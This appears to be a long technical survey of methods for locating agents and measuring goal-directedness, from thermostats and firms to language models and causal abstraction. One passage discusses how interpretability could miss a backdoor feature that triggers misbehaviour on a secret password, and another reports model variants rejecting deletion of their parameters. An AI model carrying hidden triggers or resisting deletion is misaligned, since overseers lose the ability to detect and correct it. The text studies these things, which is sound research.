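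A Markov blanket is symmetrical. The variables that separate a thermostat from its room also separate the room from the thermostat, so if we swap the labels "sensory" and "active", the room becomes the thing with the blanket. Beck and Ramstead accept this, noting that a blanket's behaviour reflects how both sides respond. In their example of a burning fuse, the hidden variable for the environment even tracked the flame's position better than the variable for the flame's inside.

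Beck and Ramstead count two objects as the same type if their blankets behave in the same way, whatever goes on inside them. A lookup table and a planner that always gave the same answers would therefore be the same type. A blanket gives us a candidate border, but we need separate evidence that whatever is inside has a goal. For example, a flame on a fuse keeps itself going by heating the fuel ahead of it, but we wouldn't normally say that its goal is to reach the end.

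## Tests for goals at a chosen level

The formulas for effective information (EI), the CP score, Φ, the Ψ criterion and Markov blankets contain probabilities and states, but no objective. A high score therefore can't show that a system is trying to achieve anything. Researchers have developed separate tests for goals, which they apply to a system after choosing its border and grain. The tests give different results for quite simple systems, largely because some depend only on what a system does, while another depends on what it would do if its actions had different effects.

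### Changing what an action does

Kenton and colleagues test whether a system would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. Their main example is a mouse that starts on the middle square of three and can turn left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose and a 0.25 probability of ending up on the other. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse turns right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it turns left, the probability is 0.3.

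The model has three ordinary variables: the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each also has a *mechanism variable* for the rule that produces it. These are the mouse's decision rule, the chance of slipping and the chance that the cheese is on the right. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and checks whether another responds, while holding the rest fixed. Each change lasts for many trials so the mouse can learn about it. If the cheese is moved to the left nine times out of ten, the mouse will learn to turn left. It will also learn to turn left if the ice usually carries it the wrong way, with the cheese still usually on the right.

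Two further checks separate goals from means. First, the experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to the ice, so its position was only a means to the cheese. Next, the experimenter makes the mouse's position independent of its choice. The mouse then stops adapting to the cheese as well, which confirms that it adapted because of what its choice would bring about. The procedure labels the choice a decision and the cheese a goal.

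An ordinary thermostat fails this test because its wiring stays the same if someone replaces the heater with a cooler. It passes only as part of a larger system that includes its manufacturer and is observed over years instead of minutes. A thermostat that detected the room getting colder and reversed its rule would pass on its own. A language model with frozen weights might also pass, since it can respond to a prompt that describes the change.

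This test can also distinguish a lookup table from a planner that gives the same answers. If we give both the information that the consequences of their answers have changed, only the planner will revise its answers.

The grain of the model affects how many agents the procedure finds. Kenton and colleagues analyse a learning system in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts the reward for each one. When the model includes all the variables, the procedure finds two agents: an actor that follows the critic's advice and a critic that tries to predict accurately. A coarser model with fewer variables contains a single agent that tries to influence the reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both models as accurate.

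The procedure can fail when agents share a goal. If a robot is helping a person get what the person wants, the procedure labels all their decisions as those of one agent. It also requires experiments on the rules themselves, and these experiments are easy to run in a simulation but rarely possible with a firm or a brain.

### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, need only a record of behaviour. They compare two explanations of it. A *device* follows a rule that maps inputs to outputs, while an *agent* chooses outputs that serve a goal, with occasional mistakes. If we consider the two equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

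P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

The paper tests this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device explanation is that the triangle follows a fixed rule, choosing each move based on what is in front of it and its last move. There are 24 such situations and four possible moves, so there are about 280 trillion possible rules. The agent explanation is that the triangle is heading for one of the balloons. The table shows how many bits each explanation needs to encode the triangle's path, converted from the natural logarithms in the paper. The explanation with the shorter encoding is favoured, and each bit of difference doubles the odds in its favour.

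| Path | Bits as a device | Bits as an agent | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running in circles | 26.0 | 54.1 | Device |
| Following the walls | 29.0 | 65.7 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 | Agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 120.5 | 103.9 | Agent |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 93.0 | 43.7 | Agent |
| Random moves | 204.3 | 207.9 | Device (92%) |

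These verdicts agree with common sense, but they depend on which explanations we allow. The fifth path counts as an agent's only because Orseau and colleagues let agents change goals. With a fixed goal, the agent explanation needs 132.9 bits and the path counts as a device's. "Avoid the walls" was not on the list of goals, so the wall-follower could not have been credited with it. The random path also shows that the method must return one of the two explanations even when neither is good.

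Orseau and colleagues place a thermostat on what they call the knife edge, because "start heating if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. They think the network that proposed moves for the Go program AlphaGo is strongly suited to a description in terms of goals, because its mechanical description is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. Kenton and colleagues' test would generally exclude such a network once its weights are fixed. Kenton and colleagues also object that testing behaviour alone can lead people to mistake luck for purpose, as with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe.

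We use the two tests to answer different questions. The network's goal is the best thing to know for predicting its next move in an ordinary game, but it may lead us to predict wrongly what the network will do under new rules.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a score instead of a verdict. They ask how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. The goal takes the form of a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome. For a single decision, the predicted probability of each option is proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β represents how competently the system pursues the goal. The score, called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), uses whichever β predicts best:

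MEG = max over β of the average of [log₂ P_β(decision) − log₂(1 / number of options)]

With several decisions, we add up the terms for each one, and the predictions also take later rewards into account.

Suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and turns towards it 80% of the time. The best β predicts exactly that 80%, so the average of log₂ P_β is 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = −0.72. A random guess gives −1, so MEG is 0.28 bits out of a possible 1. (The paper uses natural logarithms, which give 0.19 out of 0.69.)

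The EI from the cheese's side to the mouse's turn is also 0.28 bits. If a door shuts in front of the cheese whichever way the mouse turns, EI stays at 0.28 bits, because the mouse still responds to the cheese in the same way. But MEG's formula, unlike EI's, includes an objective. MEG for getting the cheese falls to zero, because a system can't be goal-directed towards something it can't affect, as MacDermott and colleagues prove.

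If we don't know the goal, we can search a set of utility functions for the one with the highest MEG. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a small grid world with a cliff, using a neural network to represent the possible goals. Scores fell towards zero as they made the system act more randomly. When they widened the target area from one square to four, the score for the stated goal fell, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence that the system is trying to reach it. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the system always went to the nearest target squares, which a narrower goal described better than the stated one.

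MEG has several weaknesses:

- A system that always does the opposite of what a goal requires gets the same score as one that always achieves it. If we replace a thermostat's heater with a cooler, the thermostat now does the wrong thing every time, but its MEG for keeping the room comfortable is still 1 bit. Adding a minus sign for worse-than-random performance would fix this.
- Any system that never acts randomly gets the highest possible score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does. We therefore have to exclude its own actions from the possible goals, which is why measuring a language model against the text it writes would reveal little.
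- MEG often can't separate goals from means. If a system can affect next week only through tomorrow, it scores at least as high for some goal about tomorrow as for its goal about next week.
- Two almost identical systems can have very different scores if one different move at the start takes them into different situations.

### Measurements on language models

A system may also fail at a task because it lacks the ability, which a test of behaviour can mistake for a lack of interest. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for this by measuring ability separately:

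goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each reading has an error of around 10%. With five blocks, the total height averages 15 cm for a random pair and 17.5 cm for the best pair. Suppose a model, when tested on measuring alone, does well enough to reach 17 cm, but builds a tower of only 16 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or one half.

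Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that were available in early 2025. They ran each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but went ahead with a poor design. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

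The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which is some evidence that the score reflects a stable property of each model. But the score measures only pursuit of the assigned goal. A model trained to finish quickly may measure each block once because it is pursuing that goal very well.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also looked inside the model. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a small model from OpenAI, to walk to a goal square on 300 fully visible grids, ten times each. The share of moves that were optimal fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, as we would expect if the model was responding to the goal and not to incidental features of the layout.

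Other grids contained a key. When the model needed it to open a door, it succeeded in all 100 runs. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. A test based only on the goal in the prompt would have counted these moves simply as errors.

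They then trained a separate network to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. This supports the idea that the model was often pursuing the goal with a mistaken map. However, on an open grid two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal, so a wrong map would make some wrong moves look right by chance. Changing the activity at a single layer also did not change the model's moves, so we don't know whether the model used this map to choose them.

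Both teams assumed the border and grain in advance, treating one running model as the candidate agent and each action as a decision. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more sceptical of behavioural tests in general. According to Arghal and colleagues' summary of it, such tests work less well when goals are coarse or poorly specified, or when several agents interact.

### Does agency depend on a frame of reference?

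Abel and colleagues argue that no test can avoid choices like these. They start from a common definition that requires an agent to have four properties, and argue that an observer must make a choice before judging any of them.

| Property | What the observer must choose | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It is separate from its surroundings | Where to draw the boundary | A person's stick may or may not count as part of the person |
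| It is the source of its own actions | Which variables to include in the causal model | The same variable can be a decision in one model and a goal in another |
| It has goals | What counts as a meaningful goal | A goal that values every outcome equally is consistent with any behaviour |
| It adapts its behaviour in pursuit of them | Which changes count as adapting | A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, but the rule never changes |

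Since agency requires all four properties, they conclude that any measurement of it depends on the whole set of choices. Their argument is philosophical, and they acknowledge that they have no formal proof or exact definition of a reference frame.

The argument convincingly explains what we must specify before measuring anything, but it gives less support to the claim that these choices are arbitrary. Kenton and colleagues describe three people who model the design of a thermometer. The first includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the accuracy of its readings, so the blueprint is the decision and accuracy is the goal. The second leaves out the blueprint, which makes the thermometer the decision. The third leaves out accuracy, which makes the thermometer the goal. The labels change, but the models don't contradict each other, because each describes part of the same process.

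Some choices are also better than others. MEG scores a goal zero if it assigns every outcome the same value, because such a goal predicts nothing. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that we might choose frames by how well they predict or explain. If one frame clearly did best by that standard, choosing it would not be arbitrary.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that frame-dependence makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. It proposes three ordered classes of information processing, with agency possible only in the highest. But a property that depends on a frame can still be objective. For example, a train passenger's speed is zero relative to the seat and 100 km/h relative to the track. The proposed hierarchy also still needs a frame, because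 we have to decide where a system ends before we can study how it processes information from outside.

The exclusion rule of integrated information theory picks out a privileged level, but only for consciousness, and nobody has yet derived a similar rule for agency. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) notes that some thinkers regard even an individual mind as made of smaller agents, which would leave no privileged level.

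### Scoring a thermostat and its room

We can test for goals after using the tools for finding grain and borders. We first propose a candidate, for example by looking for a Markov blanket, and check that its coarse description is closed given its inputs. We then choose possible goals outside the candidate and calculate how well they predict its behaviour. Finally, we change the effects of its actions to see whether it adapts.

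Suppose a badly insulated room is always too hot an hour after the heater is on and too cold an hour after it is off. The thermostat switches the heater on when the room is too cold and off when it is too hot. Because Markov blankets are symmetrical, the thermostat and the room are both candidate agents, and both are closed given their inputs.

The thermostat has a MEG of 1 bit, the maximum, for the goal of never leaving the room too hot or too cold for two hours in a row. But the room also has a MEG of 1 bit, for the goal of never leaving the heater on or off for two hours in a row. The room warms up when the heater is on, which makes the thermostat switch the heater off, and cools down when the heater is off, which makes the thermostat switch it back on. This is an absurd goal for a room, but some definitions of an agent, such as Biehl's working definition, allow any goal.

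Changing the effects of what each one does distinguishes the thermostat from the room. If we replace the heater with a cooler, the manufacturer will eventually rewire the thermostat. If we instead rewire the thermostat so that a hot room keeps the heater on, the room still warms up whenever the heater is on. Only the thermostat is part of a larger system that adapts to get a certain result.

A search over many candidates and goals also needs a correction for luck. Suppose a system makes ten yes-or-no choices at random, and we compare them with 1,024 goals that each require a different sequence of choices. One goal will fit perfectly and appear to score 10 bits. Orseau and colleagues avoid this by dividing the prior probability among the goals, which lowers each goal's score by exactly 10 bits here. MEG has no such penalty, so we would need to test the best-fitting goal on new behaviour.

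### A worker inside a firm

A tie is harder to resolve when one candidate contains the other. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) explains how blankets can nest this way in groups of interacting agents. The parts of each member's blanket that face the outside world together form the group's blanket, while the parts that face other members become internal to the group. A worker and their firm can therefore both have blankets.

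Suppose a sales manager sets prices each day and receives a share of the firm's profit. The goal of profit and the goal of a larger bonus both predict the prices well. We can't use the higher score to decide whether the manager or the firm is the agent, because the maximum MEG grows with the number of decisions. If each of 250 daily prices is either high or low, the manager can score at most 250 bits. The firm's decisions include those prices and everyone else's decisions, so its maximum is higher. Like EI, MEG also adds up across unrelated things, so two thermostats in different cities can score 2 bits together. Dividing each score by its maximum removes the advantage of size but may leave a tie.

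An experiment can show that the two goals are distinct. If the firm starts basing the bonus on the number of sales instead of profit, the manager may cut prices even when this loses money. If the board then notices the losses and changes the bonus back, the firm has adapted too. Both the manager and the firm pass the test, but Kenton and colleagues' procedure can't identify them as overlapping agents because it assigns each decision to only one agent.

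Philosophers disagree about whether a firm should count as an agent. According to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), Christian List defines an agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. A firm with accounts, targets and a board can plausibly meet that definition. Opponents reply that a group has only the combined agency of its members.

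The tests can't settle this dispute. They can show that the manager and the firm each respond to changes that affect their own goal, which is a good reason to keep both in a predictive model. But when the manager's bonus is simply a share of profit, every price fits both goals equally well, and we have no agreed way to decide whether a price cut is one agent's action or two, or whether to count it twice as evidence.

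## What the tools show inside neural networks

A language model contains candidate agents nested inside one another, as a firm contains its workers. The smallest is a single unit, which holds one number while the model processes a piece of text. An *attention head* is a larger component that brings in information from earlier words, and a *circuit* is a group of components that perform one task together. A *forward pass* runs the text once through all the layers and gives a probability for each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word). To write a reply, a program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The text this loop produces usually expresses a character.

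### Which level do people mean by the agent?

Recent accounts mostly favour the two highest levels. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) describes a language-model agent as a prompt that states what the agent is and a loop that feeds earlier outputs back in, sometimes with records from a database. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah treat the character as the agent. They think that models first learn to simulate many characters from their training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a user interacts with the Assistant much as a reader does with a character in a story.

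Marks and colleagues leave open whether a model has any source of agency apart from the Assistant character. Anthropic says in *persona selection model*, its summary of the same work, that it is unsure whether later training also gives models goals beyond writing plausible text. If it does, the character and the network could be two agents with different goals, like the sales manager and the firm.

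A search inside the network could also miss the goal. According to *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, a system can hold its goals and beliefs in its weights, in the text it is reading or in an external memory. Suppose an operator stores the instruction "find the cheapest flight" in a file that the model reads at every step. If someone edits the file, the system pursues a different goal even though its weights are the same, so the boundary of that agent has to include the file.

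*Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) proposes connecting the character to the levels beneath it by matching each statement about the agent's identity to conditions on the system's details. For example, "its name is Alice" may require the word "Alice" to appear in the operator's standing instructions. This works like a coarse-graining, since many different texts meet the condition. But the condition describes the model's input, and a model can be given a character's description without acting in character.

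A model's own answer also tells us little about which level of the system is the agent, because experimenters can change which level the model defends. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) compares versions of five models that identify with their weights, with a single running instance, or with a whole agent that includes its tools. The whole-agent versions rejected deleting the model's parameters in 19–70% of responses, and in four of the five models they did so less often than the versions that identified with their weights.

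### Too many states to list

The formal tools mostly start from a system's lowest-level description. An exact calculation of effective information (EI) or Φ needs the full transition matrix, and a network of only 300 on–off units has 2³⁰⁰ states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Units in real networks take many more than two values.

Researchers therefore make smaller calculations. *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory* (Marrow, Michaud and Hoel, 2020) measured EI from one layer to the next in tiny networks. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) measured synergy between two components at a time. *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (Pigozzi and Levin, 2026) reduced a layer of 64 units to two averages. With each shortcut,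 the researcher has to choose the parts before measuring anything, which partly settles the question in advance.

### Effective information during training

Marrow and colleagues set all the neurons in a layer to random values and measured effective information (EI), which is how much information the next layer carried about those values. For a single connection between two neurons with a common S-shaped response function, EI was highest when the connection's weight was about 2.72. The second neuron barely responds if the weight is much smaller and is nearly always at its maximum if the weight is much larger, so in both cases its value carries little information about the first. The largest weights in a network are therefore not necessarily its strongest causal links.

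They then tracked EI while training two kinds of network, three times each. One classified iris flowers and had layers of 4, 5, 5 and 3 neurons. The other recognised handwritten digits and had layers of 25, 6, 6 and 5, so they shrank the images to 25 pixels and used only five of the ten digits. EI changed most while the network's error was falling fastest. It was roughly flat once the network had begun to overfit, improving on its training examples but not on new ones.

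Even at this size, each measurement used ten million random samples. In tests, that was enough for EI to settle in layers up to six neurons wide. The digit network's first layer has 25 inputs, and sorting each input's values into eight bins gives about 4 × 10²² combinations, so the figures for that layer are less certain than the others.

*On Causal Inference for Data-free Structured Pruning* (2021) later adapted the measure to decide which neurons to remove from a network. Neither study looked for an agent, or even for the best level of description. Marrow and colleagues tracked the EI of one description of the network over time. They didn't group the neurons and check whether the groups scored higher, so they didn't test for causal emergence.

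### A synergistic core in the middle layers

Synergy measures need only recordings, so researchers can apply them to much larger models. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues gave several open language models prompts from six kinds of task, from correcting grammar to writing a dialogue in which one character comforts another. They recorded the attention heads while each model wrote 100 tokens, treating each token as one time step. They reduced each head's output, a long list of numbers, to a single number for its overall size. In one model, DeepSeek V2 Lite, they instead recorded *experts*, blocks of the network that the model uses selectively.

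For every pair of attention heads, one study estimated how much synergistic and how much redundant information persisted from one token to the next. It averaged each head's figures over all its pairs, ranked the heads on each measure, and subtracted one rank from the other. Heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, while those in the early and late layers were mostly redundant. The pattern appeared in models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In Pythia-1B, which has public snapshots from throughout training, it was absent at first and developed gradually, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

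Three interventions suggest that the synergistic heads are important:

- Switching heads off in order, starting with the most synergistic, changed the model's next-token predictions more than switching them off in random order.
- Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads lowered accuracy on a set of mathematics problems more than adding noise to a random quarter. Adding it to the most redundant quarter did the least damage.
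- The researchers trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, while updating only half of its heads. With reinforcement learning, updating the synergistic half gave better results than updating a random half, by about 1.4 standard deviations, and better results than updating the redundant half, by about 5. There were five runs of each. With supervised training on example solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

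This is good evidence that the ranking finds heads that matter, but weaker evidence that they matter *because* they are synergistic. The random heads came from the whole model, while the synergistic ones were concentrated in the middle layers, which might matter more for some other reason. Comparing synergistic heads with other heads from the same layers would help settle this.

Reducing each head's output to its size also discards most of what the head contributes. Outputs of (3, 4) and (−3, −4) both have size 5, although they push the next layer in opposite directions. The study also leaves out the model's other main component, the feedforward layers, which contain a large share of its parameters. Riedl and Rosas add that the result covers only synergy between pairs, and that the theory doesn't specify whether a "part" should be a neuron, a head, an expert or a layer.

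The core is a useful place to look for components that support difficult tasks, but it isn't a candidate agent yet. It has no fixed boundary, since the researchers used the top quarter of heads in one experiment and the top half in another. They also didn't test whether these heads pursue a goal together.

### Causal emergence and reward

Pigozzi and Levin studied systems with an explicit objective. They trained neural networks by reinforcement learning in six simulated environments, which ranged from keeping a pendulum upright to surviving in a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. In each environment, they ran every combination of two learning algorithms and two network designs ten times.

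The researchers measured a layer of 64 units just before the part of the network that chooses an action. They estimated how much information each pair of units shared from one step to the next, treated these estimates as link strengths, and split the layer in two where the links were weakest. They then averaged the units in each half. Their measure of causal emergence is the information about the future that the two averages provide together and neither provides alone.

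Averaging makes the calculation possible, but it can hide changes in individual units. If one unit rises whenever another in the same half falls by the same amount, their average stays constant and the measure misses both changes.

To compare emergence with reward, Pigozzi and Levin summarised how emergence varied over time, using features such as its trend and number of peaks. They then scored how closely the overall change in these features pointed towards higher reward, from −1 (the opposite direction) to 1 (exactly that direction).

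| Environment | Alignment of the overall change | Average alignment of single steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Lunar lander | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Two-legged robot (2D) | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Two-legged robot (3D) | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Four-legged robot | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Minecraft-like survival game | −0.95 | 0.00 |

The association is strong in some environments, but in the hardest task it ran in the opposite direction, which Pigozzi and Levin suggest may reflect a longer period of exploration. Standard measures of the same layer, such as its entropy, had alignment scores that weren't significantly different from causal emergence's, so the association isn't specific to causal emergence.

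In all six environments, causal emergence during the first fifth of training predicted the final reward better than any single standard measure did. The standard measures combined did better than causal emergence in four environments and worse in one. Adding causal emergence to the combination improved predictions in three environments and did not worsen them in the other three. Causal emergence seems to be a useful summary of how learning is going, with some information that the other measures lack.

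Pigozzi and Levin say that their results can't show whether causal emergence helps a network learn. They also describe causal emergence as a measure of "selfhood", but they chose in advance which layer to treat as the self. To locate the agent, they would have had to compare that layer with other layers, the whole network, and systems that include part of the environment.

### From one pass to the text loop

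Measurements inside a network may also miss computation that a language model does by writing. Riedl and Rosas note that a forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much information it can combine. A model that writes out its reasoning can solve part of a problem, store the result in the text and read it back later. They conjecture that such models have less synergy within each pass than ordinary ones. If they are right, a more capable system could have a low synergy score within the network, because more of the combining happens through the text.

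Φ also distinguishes a single forward pass from the text loop. Signals in a single pass run only forwards, so its Φ is zero. Marrow and colleagues work around this by subtracting what a layer's individual connections transmit from the layer's EI, but the result can be negative and doesn't select a border. In the text loop, the chosen token returns to the first layer, so a signal from the end of the network can affect the beginning. Later passes can also reuse stored results from earlier ones, but these only feed into higher layers. The token is therefore the only way back to the start, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens it carries at most about 17 bits. A search for the least damaging cut would naturally begin there. Even if the loop had a high Φ, the unfolding argument would still apply, because a long enough chain of forward passes could produce the same text.

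### Are the layers rounds of renormalisation?

The layers of a deep network look rather like successive rounds of coarse-graining. In 2014, the physicists Pankaj Mehta and David Schwab made the comparison precise for restricted Boltzmann machines in *An exact mapping between the variational renormalization group and deep learning*. These machines have a visible layer for the data, a hidden layer, and connections only between the two. Training adjusts the connections until the visible layer reproduces the statistics of the data. Mehta and Schwab showed that we can read the hidden units as coarse-grained versions of the visible ones, and that this coarse-graining is exact if the machine reproduces the data perfectly.

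The mapping is correct, but it doesn't guarantee coarse-graining. In an Ising chain with coupling K = 1, for example, we can place a hidden spin between each pair of neighbours and couple it to both with a strength of 1.34. Summing over the hidden spins gives the visible ones a coupling of 1, so the machine reproduces the data perfectly. Because the arrangement is symmetrical, summing over the visible spins instead gives the hidden ones a coupling of 1 too. The hidden layer is therefore a copy of the original chain, with the same number of spins and the same law.

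A designer can prevent this by making the hidden layer smaller, but Koch-Janusz and Ringel found that a network trained to reproduce its data may still keep the wrong features.

Large trained networks are also very different from the systems that renormalisation was designed for. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) distinguishes systems made of many similar parts, such as gases, from systems that learn or evolve, in which each part is adjusted individually to a complex environment. Language models are in the second group and, like brains and firms, have no obvious blocks to coarse-grain.

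In 2025, Lauren Greenspan, Dmitry Vaintrob and other researchers associated with the AI safety organisation PIBBSS proposed adapting renormalisation to interpretability, the study of how networks work internally. They hope to sort a network's features by scale and separate those that shape its overall behaviour from details we can ignore. Sorting by scale requires a substitute for physical distance.

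One option is to call a feature relevant if changing it has a large effect on the model's output. To use this test for safety, we would have to choose the inputs carefully. Suppose a model behaves well until it reads a secret password. The feature that detects the password has almost no effect on the output when the model reads ordinary text, so a coarse-graining based on ordinary text would discard the feature that matters most for safety. Even if the method found the right features, these would be good variables for predicting the model but might not be parts of an agent.

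### Matching interventions at two levels

Krakauer and colleagues argue that we shouldn't call an ability emergent just because it appears suddenly as models grow. In one family of models, accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 1% with 6 billion parameters to 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. We can't tell from this jump how the largest model adds. Krakauer and colleagues think emergence also requires a simpler description of what happens inside the network that lets us ignore the finer details.

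*Causal abstraction* is the main alternative to the information measures for justifying a high-level description. A researcher proposes a simple high-level model and checks whether interventions on it have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network, rather than scoring many groupings.

Suppose we think a network adds two-digit numbers by tracking whether to carry a one. We run it on 27 + 64, which needs a carry, and on 18 + 11, which doesn't. We then take the part of the network's state that we think holds the carry, and copy it from the second run into the first. If we are right, the network should now answer 81 instead of 91. We repeat this for many pairs of sums, and the share of answers that match our prediction is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

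This test avoids some of the problems with EI. It gives no bonus for having fewer states. It also exposes ambiguous macro interventions, because every way of setting the carry to zero should have the effect that the high-level model predicts. *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (2026) links this kind of consistency to lumpability, which also requires all members of a group to behave alike.

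*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under intervention doesn't by itself show where the network holds the carry. A stricter test assigns each high-level variable its own block of neurons. But networks often spread one piece of information over many neurons, so researchers usually begin with an *alignment map*, an invertible function that converts the neurons' values into new coordinates. They swap one or more of those coordinates between runs and convert the result back. A common method, distributed alignment search, trains the map to make the interventions match.

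### When the map does the computing

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test becomes empty if the alignment map can be any invertible function. We can then match any network to any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer keeps all the information about the input.
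- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The steps of the algorithm can be placed in the order of the network's layers.
- The network performs the task correctly.

For example, one small task is to read four bits and answer "yes" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. A lookup table stores all 16 answers. Its internal state is just a copy of the input, so it never compares the first two bits.

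Now we rewrite its state (a, b, c, d) as (m, a, c, d), where m is 1 if a and b match and 0 if they don't. We can always convert back, because a and m together determine b. For the input 0011, m is 1 and the table outputs "yes". If we replace m with 0, taken from an input such as 1000, the state converts back to 0111, and the table outputs "no". An algorithm that first compared a with b would also switch from "yes" to "no". The two outputs match for every pair of inputs, so the lookup table passes the test, even though the comparison we attributed to it happens in the alignment map.

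The same trick could make a lookup table of good moves match a program that plans its moves. Matching an agent-like algorithm is therefore not enough to show that a network plans.

Sutter and colleagues also tried flexible maps on real networks. On a task much like the one with four bits, they reached over 80% accuracy with a small network whose weights were still random. They then tested language models on a task about names. For example, if a text says that Juana and Kristi found a mango and then continues "Kristi gave it to", the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names.

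Their flexible map matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size they tried. They could also fit it to models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map gave nearly perfect results at every stage. A linear map came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained.

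The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, not that we can learn it from examples or that it will work on new ones. Sutter and colleagues' map had low accuracy on names it hadn't seen in training, whereas a genuine variable for the order of the names should work for any names.

### Linear maps can mislead too

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate, stretch and combine directions but can't compute whether two bits match. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a large pretrained language model, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do have such representations. Allowing only linear maps is therefore reasonable, but it assumes that networks represent causal variables linearly.

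It also isn't always enough. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model with an added neuron that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman. No other part of the model reads this neuron. A separate direction in the model's state controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

For example, let g be −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, and let v control the verb, which is singular if v is below zero and plural if it is above. We rewrite the state as g and w, where w = v − 5g. Suppose a sentence about a man has v = −1, so w = −1 + 5 = 4. If we copy in g = +1 from a sentence about a woman and keep w the same, v becomes 4 + 5 = 9 and the verb becomes plural. Gender then appears to control the verb, but only because of how our map defines w, since the model never uses gender to choose the verb.

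*Parasite Features* reports the same problem with a variable researchers might expect to find, the carry in two-digit addition. In Llama 3.1 8B, simple rotations had failed to find a carry variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map produced one that responded well to interventions. When the researchers removed the two directions the map had used, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random directions left it at 99.1% on average. Networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this isn't conclusive, but it strongly suggests that the model doesn't rely on those directions to add.

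### Checks for any search over levels

In every search over coarse-grainings, the rule that computes the macro description from the micro one plays the role of the alignment map. If that rule is flexible enough, a high score may reflect the rule rather than the system.

This matters more now that researchers train neural networks to find the rule. Yuan and colleagues describe one such method, the Neural Information Squeezer, whose latest version searches directly for macro variables with high EI. Riedl and Rosas mention a similar approach that learns a macro variable by maximising the Ψ criterion. These methods avoid listing every possible grouping, which would be impossible, but a powerful network can also do some of the computing itself, as the alignment map did for the lookup table.

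The failures of causal abstraction suggest that researchers should decide how flexible the rule may be before they begin, and prefer simple rules to complicated ones with similar scores. They should run the same search on an untrained network, where a high score would be a warning, and test the result on inputs unlike those used in the search. They should also remove whatever they found and check that the network performs worse. The synergistic core did well on this last check and was absent from untrained networks, which makes it more convincing than a map of synergy alone would be.

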